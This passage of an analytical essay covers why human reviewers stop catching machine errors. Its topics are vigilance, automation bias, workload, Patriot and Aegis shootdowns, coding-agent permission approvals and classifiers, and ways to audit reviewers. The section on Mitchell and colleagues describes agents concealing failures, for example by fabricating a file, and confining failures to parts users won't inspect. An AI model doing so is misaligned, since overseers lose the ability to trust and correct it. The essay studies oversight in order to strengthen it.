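The decline in people's attention over time on a task is one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, according to Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) in *Advances in vigilance research*, but its cause is still disputed after more than 75 years. Many researchers think attention draws on a limited resource that people restore by resting. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (2026) reports that regular feedback can also lessen the decline, which is hard to reconcile with that view.

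People on a long watch may report fewer signals because they have become less able to tell a signal from the background, because they want more evidence before reporting one, or because they have stopped looking for a while. Researchers find these causes hard to separate because most people on watch raise hardly any false alarms. Someone who grows more cautious should report fewer real signals and fewer false ones. But if false alarms are already near zero, only reports of real signals can drop, and the person appears to have become less able to detect them. Klein and Feltmate accept that this explains some of the reported loss of ability, though not all of it. The cause matters to an employer because reviewers who notice problems but hesitate to report them need an easy way to raise a doubt, while reviewers who have stopped looking need a break.

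Attention does not decline at the same rate in everyone. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025) notes that some studies find no decline at all, and that the decline may be clearer in a group's average than in any one person. A rule that relieves every reviewer after 30 minutes will relieve some of them too late.

### Complacency

People monitoring an automated system become complacent only when they also have another task to do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh demonstrated this in a 1993 experiment in which people supervised an automated system that sometimes failed. The system's reliability was constant for one group and varied for the other. When people had other tasks as well, the constant-reliability group was detecting substantially fewer failures than the other group after about 20 minutes. When monitoring was their only task, both groups detected failures very efficiently.

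This suggests that complacency depends largely on where people direct their attention. Someone with three tasks, one of which seems to need no supervision, will attend to the other two. That is sensible up to a point, and becomes complacency only when the person checks the third task too little given the errors that still occur. An employer who gives reviewers extra duties because the machine is running well creates much the same conditions as the experiment.

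A failure brings attention back, but perhaps not for long. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) put 40 people in a simulated car with level 3 automation and let them watch YouTube while it drove. On one drive, the car twice swerved strongly towards the next lane. Drivers monitored the road more as soon as the failure began, but their monitoring fell as soon as it ended. The researchers had expected a slower decline, as drivers revised their idea of what the car could do. Trust in the car later recovered completely.

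These drives lasted 15 minutes, and the drivers had little or no experience of automated driving. A real near miss might affect people for longer. The same drivers also monitored more and took over more often on a drive through heavy rain, with repeated small swerves and part of their payment apparently at stake. A continuing sign of risk may therefore keep people watching better than the memory of a failure does.

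### Automation bias in single decisions

Bad advice can mislead even a careful reviewer. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to give the product credibility. Of the other 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

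Part of that gap arises because correct suggestions helped readers, so it does not show how far wrong advice lowered their accuracy below what they would have achieved alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that did measure this. Correct advice greatly improved their accuracy, while wrong advice lowered it significantly below the baseline.

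In the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that complacency and automation bias affect both experts and beginners. Simple practice does not overcome complacency, and training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, which can affect teams as well as individuals. They explain both problems by how people allocate attention. Experts still have to divide their attention between tasks, and they have the same reason as beginners to take it away from a machine that is usually right. Telling people to be careful may change their intentions, but it does not reduce the competing demands on their attention.

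Their conclusion about expertise now looks a little too strong, because expertise probably does protect people to some degree. In the mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating despite wrong advice more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, though they still got more than half of the wrongly labelled cases wrong. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation with radiology residents, the estimated odds of automation bias at the higher level of training were about one eleventh of those at the lower level. That study was small and used written case descriptions instead of images, so the true advantage could be much smaller.

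*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explaining the machine's reasoning to the reviewer does not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong recommendations. It also reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to check independently, and that difficulty is often why they wanted a machine's help.

### Errors that have become rare

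In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for objects such as tools in cluttered pictures made of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025), the main result was that people missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Researchers have since found the same pattern with mammograms, skin lesions, baggage scans and road hazards, and trained radiologists and airport screeners are also susceptible.

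Missing a rare target in an image is a different problem from missing a signal on a long watch, where the signal is brief and a person who looks away at the wrong moment misses it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016) points out that a mammogram stays on the screen until the reader decides to move on. The usual explanation for missed targets is that people who seldom find anything give up each search sooner. Eye-tracking studies also show that they often never look directly at the rare target, and are more likely to dismiss it when they do.

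*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) challenges this account. The researchers had 60 people search for a T among Ls in 1,420 displays, with a T in either 10% or 50% of them. After a quarter of the displays, the program asked whether the person had been thinking about the search or about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the difference in misses between rare and common targets. If that is right, people miss rare targets largely because they get bored, and breaks should help. But the researchers varied only how often the T appeared and relied on people's own reports of mind wandering, so the evidence that mind wandering caused the misses is indirect.

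Most attempts to fix the problem have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including making people wait before they answer and showing them which parts of the picture they have not yet looked at. Having two people search gave mixed results. In the paper's first experiment, 102 students looked for a T in 250 displays, one in ten of which contained it. Becker and colleagues mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T and gave feedback after each one. This helped the students find more of the real targets without raising more false alarms.

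The benefit was narrow, however. When students had to look for either a T or an O, it depended on how often the extra displays contained the same letter. Eye tracking suggested that the students had become better at picking out features of the letter they saw often, and were not searching more thoroughly. A bank that regularly plants forged signatures among its reviewers' cases might therefore make them better at spotting forged signatures and no better at spotting altered amounts. (Planted errors also have a use as a test of whether reviewers are still looking.)

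### How a better machine can leave more missed errors

A more accurate machine makes errors rarer, and so can lower the share that people catch. Whether more errors get through depends on which changes faster. If a machine handles $N$ cases, makes errors in a share $p$ of them, and reviewers miss a share $m$ of those errors, the number that nobody catches is

$$N \times p \times m$$

In 10,000 cases, a machine that is wrong half the time makes 5,000 errors. At the miss rates from the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, reviewers miss 7% of them, or 350. A machine that is wrong 1% of the time makes 100 errors, and reviewers miss 30% of them, or 30. Reviewers are far less effective at catching the better machine's errors, but far fewer errors get past them because the machine makes so many fewer.

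Reviewers can miss more errors when a machine makes fewer of them. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports data from a game in which players screen luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Suppose reviewers found a machine's errors at these rates, and its error rate fell from 1% to 0.15%. In 10,000 cases, the machine would make 15 errors instead of 100, but reviewers would miss about 11 instead of 8.

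| In 10,000 cases | Errors | Share missed | Missed | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate of 50% | 5,000 | 7% | 350 | 4,650 |
| Error rate of 1%, same reviewers | 100 | 30% | 30 | 70 |
| Error rate of 1%, luggage game | 100 | 8% | 8 | 92 |
| Error rate of 0.15%, luggage game | 15 | 73% | 11 | 4 |

The number of missed errors rises only if the share missed grows by a larger factor than the number of errors shrinks. In the game example, errors become about 7 times rarer and the share missed grows about 9 times. The share missed cannot exceed 100%, so reviewers who start by missing 8% of errors can get at most 12.5 times worse. If the machine's errors became more than 12.5 times rarer, fewer would get through even if the reviewers stopped looking altogether. The risk is greatest when reviewers have been very good and the machine improves by a moderate amount.

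The miss rates in the second example come from a game, where they depended on how rare each kind of item was rather than how rare illegal items were overall. For a deployed system, it may be more useful to count each kind of error separately. Mitroff, one of the researchers, points out that about 0.5 to 1% of mammograms contain cancer, but any particular sign of cancer can be ten times rarer. A software update may leave the total error rate almost unchanged but make one dangerous kind of error so rare that reviewers no longer look for it. Neither example accounts for the possibility that the errors remaining after an update are harder for people to recognise.

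The last column of the table shows that reviewers in the game example go from catching 92 errors in 10,000 cases to catching 4, while reading the same amount. An organisation at that point might improve safety more by adding a second automated check, or by having people examine only the cases where the machine's confidence is lowest.

### Coding agents: fewer approvals, more interruptions

AI agents bring these problems into everyday office work. A programmer using a coding agent may receive dozens of requests a day for permission to run a command, nearly all of them harmless, while trying to get something else done. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people who had used its coding agent, Claude Code, for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without asking for any approval in about 20% of sessions. By around 750 sessions, this share had risen to more than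 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent before it stops. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step (being "in the loop") to watching and stepping in when needed (being "on the loop").

The figures fit that reading, but they also fit less favourable ones. Someone who approves every step can redirect the agent by refusing a request, so switching to automatic approval would produce more interruptions even if the person paid no more attention than before. Anthropic itself says that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that new users approve each step partly because that is the default. People who reach 750 sessions are also unlikely to be typical of those who try the product.

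People most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by interruptions because it was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Others had received enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. None of the five most common reasons was to stop a dangerous action, although some of the corrections may have done so. Interruptions show that people are steering the agent towards what they want, but effective control requires more than that.

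Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a more direct test of approvals, in which 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code in a specially built environment. Once in each session, the researchers replaced a permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

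The testers would have added very little to the classifier, because they refused only 6 commands that it allowed. Together they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%. This assumes the testers would have behaved the same way with the classifier running, but complacency could have made them perform worse.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so programmers protecting their own files might do better. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people at different points. The fall could reflect tiredness, complacency or the rarity of dangerous commands, and the experiment cannot separate these causes. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was making the classifier the default in place of step-by-step approval. The programmer Simon Willison, in a comment also titled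 *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), accepts that constant requests wear people down and that the classifier is better. But he notes that it still missed 11% of the commands, and he wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads.

Even allowing generously for the artificial setting, approvals of single commands seem to have provided little control, so people who give them up lose little. It is less clear that a different kind of control has replaced them. The best evidence for this is that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes but only 3% of its individual requests. They evidently use their judgement on larger questions, though they may reject a plan because they dislike it rather than because it is unsafe. However, before the change, a quarter of interactive sessions began in a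 mode that bypasses all permission checks, and nobody knows how closely those users were watching.

People can also lose attention when they watch an agent instead of approving each request. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that the agent works nine times longer between interruptions with the classifier than under the previous default. Most turns are still short, with a median of about 45 seconds. But a person who supervises the longest ones no longer handles a stream of tedious requests and instead watches for long periods in which little happens, much as Mackworth's volunteers did when their attention declined.

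### Does overseeing an agent make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who use an agent have to pursue their own goal and supervise at the same time, while the agent produces plans, actions and results faster than they can read them. They begin to approve without looking closely, and judge the work by signs such as fluent writing or a list of citations. The more they delegate, the less they practise the judgement they need, so their skill falls as well as their attention, and the next round of approvals is worse.

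Mitchell and colleagues then extend the argument to how companies train the agents. Developers commonly train models on human feedback and judge deployed agents partly by whether users approve of their work. If tired users approve plans because they read well, and developers count those approvals as successes, training would favour agents that write confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Users would then find it even harder to notice problems. This could happen without anyone intending it. Mitchell and colleagues add that agents sometimes conceal failures, for example by fabricating a file, and that an agent able to predict which parts of its work a user will not inspect could confine its failures to those parts.

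The evidence is much stronger for some of these steps than for others. The tester experiment supports the claim that people approve requests with little scrutiny and may get worse as a session goes on. Mitchell and colleagues' case for lasting harm to people's thinking is based partly on users' own accounts and on the study of brain activity in essay writers, which they call initial evidence. They describe the training loop as potential and give no measurements of it.

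The paper responds to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. It argues that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions, and its user has to follow a plan of many steps while the agent carries it out. It also expresses doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents are improving.

A better reply is that people can adapt without getting better at approving commands. They can leave routine commands to an automated check, which seems to do that job better, and save their attention for plans and results. On this view, Mitchell and colleagues have shown a problem with one architecture, in which a person approves a long series of small steps, and other architectures may avoid it. Anthropic similarly argues against policies that require people to approve every action, because this would slow the work without necessarily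 making it safer.

Mitchell and colleagues could accept much of this, since their own proposals include automated checks before human review, limits on what an agent may do without approval, and letting people review a finished batch of work at once. They also want people to record their own view before seeing the agent's, take enforced breaks, and not approve work from which they benefit. They disagree with Anthropic mainly about whether people who no longer approve each step still judge the rest independently. They cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan described, and that code was correct if it passed its tests. A user could read every plan carefully, reject 39% of them, and still miss an agent that departs from an approved plan. Settling the disagreement would require measuring how often people who watch an agent stop a harmful action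 while they can still undo it, which the usage figures do not include.

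## Loss of time, information and authority

Reviewers can lose control of a machine even if they remain skilled and attentive. Work may reach them faster than they can check it, or an update may shift the machine's errors to places they have learned not to check. Their employer may also leave them the authority to stop the machine but penalize them when they do.

### More work for the same reviewers

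Whether reviewers have enough time is partly a matter of arithmetic. If $\lambda$ cases arrive each hour, each takes $m$ minutes to check, and $s$ reviewers are on duty, the share of their time that the work fills is

$$\rho = \frac{\lambda m}{60 s}$$

Suppose an insurer's software settles claims and five reviewers check 60 of them an hour, spending 4 minutes on each (the numbers are invented). This takes 240 of the reviewers' 300 available minutes, so $\rho$ is 80%. The software does well, and the insurer increases its load to 90 claims an hour, which need 360 minutes of review. At the old pace, the reviewers finish 75 an hour, and the backlog grows by 120 claims over an eight-hour shift. If they instead speed up to 3 minutes 20 seconds a claim, there is no backlog, and a manager who watches only the backlog will think that nothing has changed.

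Reviewers can have enough hours to handle every case and still decide too late, because cases arrive unevenly. For one reviewer who takes cases in order, with random arrivals and handling times that vary widely, a standard result in queueing theory gives the average time from arrival to decision as $m/(1-\rho)$, where $m$ is the average handling time and $\rho$ is the share of the reviewer's time spent on cases. If cases take 4 minutes on average and arrive at 12 an hour, $\rho$ is 80% and the average time to decision is 20 minutes. At 13.5 an hour, $\rho$ is 90% and the average is 40 minutes. If the insurer can recall a payment for only half an hour, the reviewer decides too late to undo an error in about 22% of cases at the lower load and 47% at the higher one.

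Cutting staff in proportion to the number of cases can also go wrong. Say half of the original 60 claims were easy ones that took 2 minutes each and half were hard ones that took 6. If a new version of the software can settle the easy claims without review, the reviewers have half as many claims but three quarters of the work. An insurer that cut its reviewers from five to three would leave them no spare time.

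The load on one group of checkers can grow unnoticed when the total number of checkers is also growing. At the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine-learning conference, reviewers each assess a few papers, and area chairs weigh the reviews against one another and help decide which papers to accept. Gan and Gan report that submissions rose by 59.8% from 2024 to 2025 but the number of area chairs rose by only 31.9%, so the load per area chair went from 11.6 papers to 14.1. The number of reviewers more than doubled in the same year, after ICLR began requiring authors to review but not to serve as area chairs. Anyone who averaged the load over all reviewers and area chairs would have concluded that it had fallen.

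| ICLR | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 7,262 | 11,603 | 19,525 |
| Area chairs | 624 | 823 | 1,634 |
| Submissions per area chair | 11.6 | 14.1 | 11.9 |
| Reviewers | 8,950 | 18,325 | 21,674 |
| Submissions per reviewer | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.90 |

Gan and Gan warn that dividing one count by another does not measure workload, although ICLR's *2025 Fact Sheet* (2025) also gives 14.1 as the average number of papers assigned to an area chair. The figures do not show that decisions got worse. The number of papers per area chair also rose at NeurIPS, another large conference in the field, from 11.2 to 13.0 in the same year.

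ICLR then nearly doubled its number of area chairs, according to its *2026 Fact Sheet* (2026), and their load fell almost to its earlier level. But submissions rose by 68% that year and reviewers by only 18%, so the shortage shifted to reviewers. ICLR (2026) counted 76,139 reviews by 18,054 people, or about 4.2 each, compared with an average of 2.6 the year before. (The 2026 average would be 3.5 if it included everyone on the list of reviewers.) The organisers had too many reviews to check by human judgement alone, so they ran two programs that detect AI-written text. They told the area chairs which reviews both had flagged as entirely AI-generated, which gave the area chairs more to judge.

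ICLR decided to limit submissions for 2027. No author may appear on more than 20 papers, and each author may submit only one paper that has no qualified reviewer among its authors. The organisers say that much of the growth in submissions came before capable AI tools, but that these tools now let people produce something resembling a research paper without being able to check its claims. A company whose AI agents produce more than its staff can review is in an easier position than a conference, because it can run the agents more slowly.

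### When the machine's errors move

People who work with a machine long enough learn where it goes wrong and check those cases most carefully. An update can suddenly make this knowledge wrong. Imagine software that reads 1,000 invoices and gets 100 of them wrong, 90 of which are handwritten. The clerks have learned to recheck every handwritten invoice, so they catch those 90 errors and miss the other 10. A new version gets only 50 invoices wrong, but 10 are handwritten and 40 are in foreign currencies, which the old version read correctly. If the clerks carry on as before, they miss 40 errors, four times as many as they used to, even though the software makes half as many.

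In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) showed that a more accurate version of the software can make the person and the software less accurate together if it behaves in ways that conflict with what the person has learned. They proposed training each new version with an extra penalty for errors that the old one did not make. Vendors could also tell reviewers which kinds of error have become more common. In the invoice example, the clerks need that information most, and an announcement that the error rate has fallen from 10% to 5% would leave it out.

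Drivers of partly automated cars are in much the same position as the clerks. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, point out that an over-the-air update can change a car's software and give the driver written notes, with no test of whether the driver has understood them. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars because the controls on Autosteer might not prevent drivers from misusing it. The remedy was another update, which made the warnings more prominent and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Drivers could skip the summary of what had changed. The US road-safety regulator opened an investigation into Autosteer and this update in April 2024. The case shows how little a company may do to keep its customers' knowledge up to date, though it doesn't show that a software change misled a driver into a crash.

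Kahn and colleagues also cite a study in which drivers who first used a more capable system carried their trust over to other systems, which could be less capable. If that holds more widely, reviewers would need a new introduction both when their own machine improves and when they move to a weaker one.

### What it costs to overrule a machine

The authority to overrule an automated system is of little use if exercising it harms the reviewer. Output targets can unintentionally have this effect. A reviewer who must clear 15 cases an hour has 4 minutes for each, so spending 20 minutes on a doubtful case uses the time for five. The missed target will appear in that day's figures, but an error the reviewer let through may never be discovered.

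Blame can have the same effect. Kahn and colleagues describe the UK Post Office scandal, in which 736 sub-postmasters were wrongly prosecuted for embezzlement because of a faulty accounting system. The people who relied on the system found it easier to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were thieves than that the software was wrong. Staff in such an organisation have good reason to keep quiet when their own figures disagree with the computer's.

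Pressure can also come from outside. During ICLR's 2026 review process, someone exploited a flaw in the conference's software and released the names of reviewers, area chairs and authors for many of the papers. ICLR then received reports of threats, harassment and attempted collusion, and reviewers felt pressured to change their scores, even though their formal powers had not changed. The organisers restored all scores to their pre-discussion values, stopped the discussion and gave every paper a new area chair.

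### How Patriot crews supervised their missiles

The best-documented case of people losing control of a machine they were supposed to supervise is probably the Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system. Its radar detects an object and its software classifies it. In 2003, two people in a van supervised the firing, under a battalion command post. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only when an operator authorises the shot (the operator is "in the loop"). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it (the operator is "on the loop"). Operators can also abort a missile in flight.

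Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. He traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system the United States briefly deployed in the 1970s to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, in crowded airspace where a target is easier to mistake for something else. Its automatic mode nevertheless gave operators few ways to influence an engagement once it had begun. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army told crews in its guidance not to use this mode.

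Crews abandoned the guidance during the 1991 Gulf War because Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles arrived too quickly for people to direct each step of the defence. They switched to automatic mode instead. There were reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but the Army was very pleased with Patriot after the war and reduced the crews' training and experience.

### Two aircraft in 2003

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Nine were against ballistic missiles. In the other two, Patriot shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. That 18% share alarmed the Army, but with so few engagements, the underlying rate could plausibly have been anywhere between about 2% and 52%. Because the rate counts only occasions when Patriot fired, the chance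 that it would fire at any particular friendly aircraft was presumably far smaller.

The software mistook the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars such as Patriot's own. The rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence, and the crew had less than 10 seconds to decide. Accounts differ on whether anyone approved a shot. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed a wrongly identified target. In a letter printed in Armed Forces Journal as *Controlling armed robots* (2011), Hawley treats both shootings as failures of the automatic mode. The difference may not matter much, because people who have a few seconds and no reason to doubt the classification have hardly more control when they approve a shot than when they fail to stop one.

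After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted an extra check before Patriot fired. Units left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Then radar interference produced a track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at the battalion command post ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only for them to prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. According to Hawley, the director either did not know about the mode or forgot it in the rush. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor's seeker picked up the F/A-18 instead.

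The standby arrangement was meant to restore human control, but it made the system harder to control because an order to prepare had become an order to fire. An Army board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile after launch. Hawley thought this unfair, because the board already knew the outcome and the crews had done what their training and commanders had taught them to do. The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, then barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence, and Patriot did not fire again in that war.

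### What the Army's assessment found

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked the Army Research Laboratory to explain how the Army had got into this position. He described the crews' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." In 2004, Hawley's team read the inquiry reports, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train and operate.

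Hawley puts most of the responsibility on decisions made long before the war. As in the plants that Bainbridge criticised, the designers had automated what they could without working out which tasks this left to the operators or whether people could do them. A series of tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft and missiles. The developers did not fully correct the problem, and the crews' training and procedures did not account for it. The Army assumed that operators would make up for the software's errors but never tested whether they could.

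The Army's board of inquiry criticised crew training for "rote drills", and crews who performed the drills well believed they were ready for combat. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Its culture, in words that Hawley quotes, favoured "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". An operator who stopped an engagement would have had to go against this training and culture after only a few seconds' thought. Complacency and automation bias can in this way become an organisation's policy as well as a failing of its staff.

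Hawley was not a neutral observer. In 1992, after failing to persuade Patriot's developers to be cautious about the automatic mode, he wrote a paper on the risks of automating air defence. (He later published it with Mares and Giammanco in *The Human Side of Automation* (2005).) He might well have seen the shootings as proof that he was right. His team also studied only two incidents, in hindsight, and had no comparison group of better-trained crews, so it could not show how much each cause contributed. But the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, soon came to similar conclusions. It recommended giving operators more control over engagements and training them on confusing situations that included surprises.

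### The Navy's Aegis

The US Navy protects its ships with Aegis, which can also fire defensive missiles without human input. Kahn and colleagues compare Aegis with Patriot and find that the two systems work in very similar ways but that the Navy and Army used them very differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify each radar track, and they can do this by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual included a warning that the equipment that distinguishes friends from enemies might well be malfunctioning.

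The Navy has had disasters as well. In 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. Kahn and colleagues report that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending. They were fighting Iranian ships at the time and had warnings of an attack. Here the machine was right and the people overrode its information, which is the opposite of what happened with Patriot. (The 1991 manual came out after this disaster, so it is weak evidence of what the crew of the Vincennes had learned.)

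A more recent case resembles the Patriot shootings more closely. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at Navy F/A-18s returning to their aircraft carrier in the Red Sea, destroying one and narrowly missing the other. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship had identified the lost jet as an anti-ship cruise missile. According to Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), Navy investigators concluded that the shooting was entirely avoidable and blamed miscommunication and a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

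These cases do not show which service's approach is safer. The literature does not give the number of Aegis engagements, so Patriot's rate of two in 11 cannot be compared with an Aegis rate, and a warship has more people to share the work than a Patriot van does. The Navy cases do show that involving more people in the decision is not enough if they are under extreme stress or have had too little chance to train together.

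### Did Patriot crews ever have control?

Much of Patriot's history fits Hawley's description of the potential for effective human control as "eroding", but several conditions for control were absent all along.

| Factor | What got worse | What was never in place |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | The Army reduced training and crew experience after 1991 | Training that went beyond drills |
| Attention and independent judgement | Success in 1991 encouraged crews to trust the software | Any test of whether crews would catch its errors |
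| Time | Ballistic missiles became the main target | Time for people to direct each step against such missiles |
| Information | Upgrades made the system more complex | Warnings to crews about known classification errors |
| Authority | Commanders came to expect quick firing | Ways to influence an automatic engagement short of stopping it |

Whether Patriot crews lost effective control or never had it probably depends on the target. Crews in the 1980s may have had effective control against aircraft in semi-automatic mode that later weakened, although nobody measured it at the time. There is no sign that they ever had it against ballistic missiles in automatic mode. Both shootings in 2003 belong to the second case, since the software had misclassified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and, in the other shooting, had falsely reported a ballistic missile.

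On this reading, the most important loss was the rule that had kept crews out of automatic mode. The Army changed its allocation decision in 1991 under wartime pressure, took the apparent success as approval, and never went back to check whether people could supervise the new arrangement. Restoring the 1980s training would have helped crews question the software, but they would still have had no more than 10 seconds to do it.

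### What the Army changed

The Army made changes to both the machine and the crews. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes Weapon Safe, a new feature that replaced the practice of putting launchers on standby. With Weapon Safe on, operators have to consent explicitly to each engagement, so making a launcher ready should no longer be enough to fire it. Hawley also wrote that year that the Army was "backing away (albeit slowly)" from using Patriot in fully automatic mode.

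The Army also tried moving the decision to fire out of the van and into a larger coordination centre at the battalion command post, modelled on the ones in Aegis cruisers. It tested this with new software in 2006. Hawley and his colleagues warned beforehand that the participating crews were completing training sessions without reaching the required standard. During the test, shootings of friendly aircraft and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent". The request to release the software nevertheless stated that all was well with the system and left most of these problems unaddressed.

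The Army only partly reformed its training. Instructors began using incidents like those of 2003 and teaching crews how to question the software's classifications. Hawley's team demonstrated a more demanding course built on repeated practice with expert instructors, and an operational Patriot unit tried it with good results. Units could then buy the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered more important. Meanwhile, the software kept changing. After a later test, the Pentagon's director of operational testing found that Patriot had become so complex that it required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

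Hawley reported in 2017 that the Army accepted that Patriot was sometimes wrong and had added oversight of decisions to fire. But it had not made training much longer, and its personnel system still reassigned people before they became truly proficient. Crews testing new software were still having incidents like those of 2003, especially when events did not follow the script.

Moving away from automatic operation also creates risk. In 2017 the Air Force still had to authorise every Patriot shot, but a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask. Hawley wants to keep the automatic mode because a large missile attack could overwhelm people who insist on approving each shot. He thinks crews need to learn from experience when to trust the software and when to look more closely, which takes longer than the Army has been willing to keep them in the job.

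## Tests that show whether people still catch errors

The US Army never tested whether Patriot crews could catch the software's mistakes. An organisation that wants to test its own reviewers can start with data it already has. Software that sends cases to a reviewer usually logs how often the reviewer overrides or edits the machine's answer, how long each approval takes and how many cases are waiting. These records take almost no effort to collect and cover every case, but they don't measure the share of errors that reviewers catch. To measure that share, the organisation has to find the errors some other way or insert some deliberately.

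### What an override rate leaves out

Take a team that checks 10,000 of a machine's decisions and overrides 50. If the machine made 200 errors, the team caught at most 25% of them. If it made 50, the team could have caught them all. With $O$ overrides and $E$ errors, the share caught lies somewhere between zero and

$$\min\left(1, \frac{O}{E}\right)$$

Reviewers who override 50 decisions may have caught no errors, because all 50 decisions may have been right. A decline in overrides is just as ambiguous, because it happens both when reviewers stop looking and when the machine improves.

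Wrong overrides also do harm. If a team overrides the system 50 times, correcting an error in 30 cases and replacing a right answer with a wrong one in 20, the net gain is only 10 cases. Gaube and colleagues use the word "synergy" for the most demanding form of oversight, in which people step in when the machine is wrong and leave it alone when it is right, so that the two together do better than either would alone. Teams with and without synergy could have the same override rate.

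To interpret the rate, an organisation needs a separate estimate of the errors that got through. It can ask an expert to re-examine a random sample of approved decisions without seeing what the machine or the reviewer concluded. If the expert checks 500 of the 9,950 approved decisions and finds 8 errors, that suggests the team missed about 160 errors in all and caught about 24% of the total, assuming that every override was right. Because the sample contains only 8 errors, the 95% confidence interval for the share caught runs from roughly 14% to 42%. This audit is large enough to show that the team misses most errors, but a much larger one would be needed to tell whether the team is getting worse.

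Approval times are most useful at the extremes. Nobody can read a 20-page loan file in four seconds, so a log full of four-second approvals is good evidence that people aren't reading. A ten-minute approval is much weaker evidence that someone read the file, because the reviewer may have been doing something else. An empty queue can mean that there are enough reviewers or, as in the insurance example, that they are rushing.

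### Seven conditions and how to check them

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists seven conditions that a human review must meet to be effective, with at least one indicator for each. The paper is about software security, where AI models now write code, defend it and attack it to find flaws, but most of the list would also apply in a hospital or a bank.

| Condition | What it requires | Indicator | Source of the data |
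|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | The reviewer can do the task unaided and practises on a schedule | Share of planted faults caught without the aid | Staged test |
| Time | The reviewer has longer than a competent person needs | Median review time against the time available; length of the queue | Routine records |
| Information | The evidence, its origin and the machine's uncertainty are on hand at the moment of decision | Fields missing from decision records | Audit of records |
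| Judgement before verdict | The reviewer records a view before seeing the machine's | Share of decisions with such a record; rate of disagreement | Records, if the software collects them |
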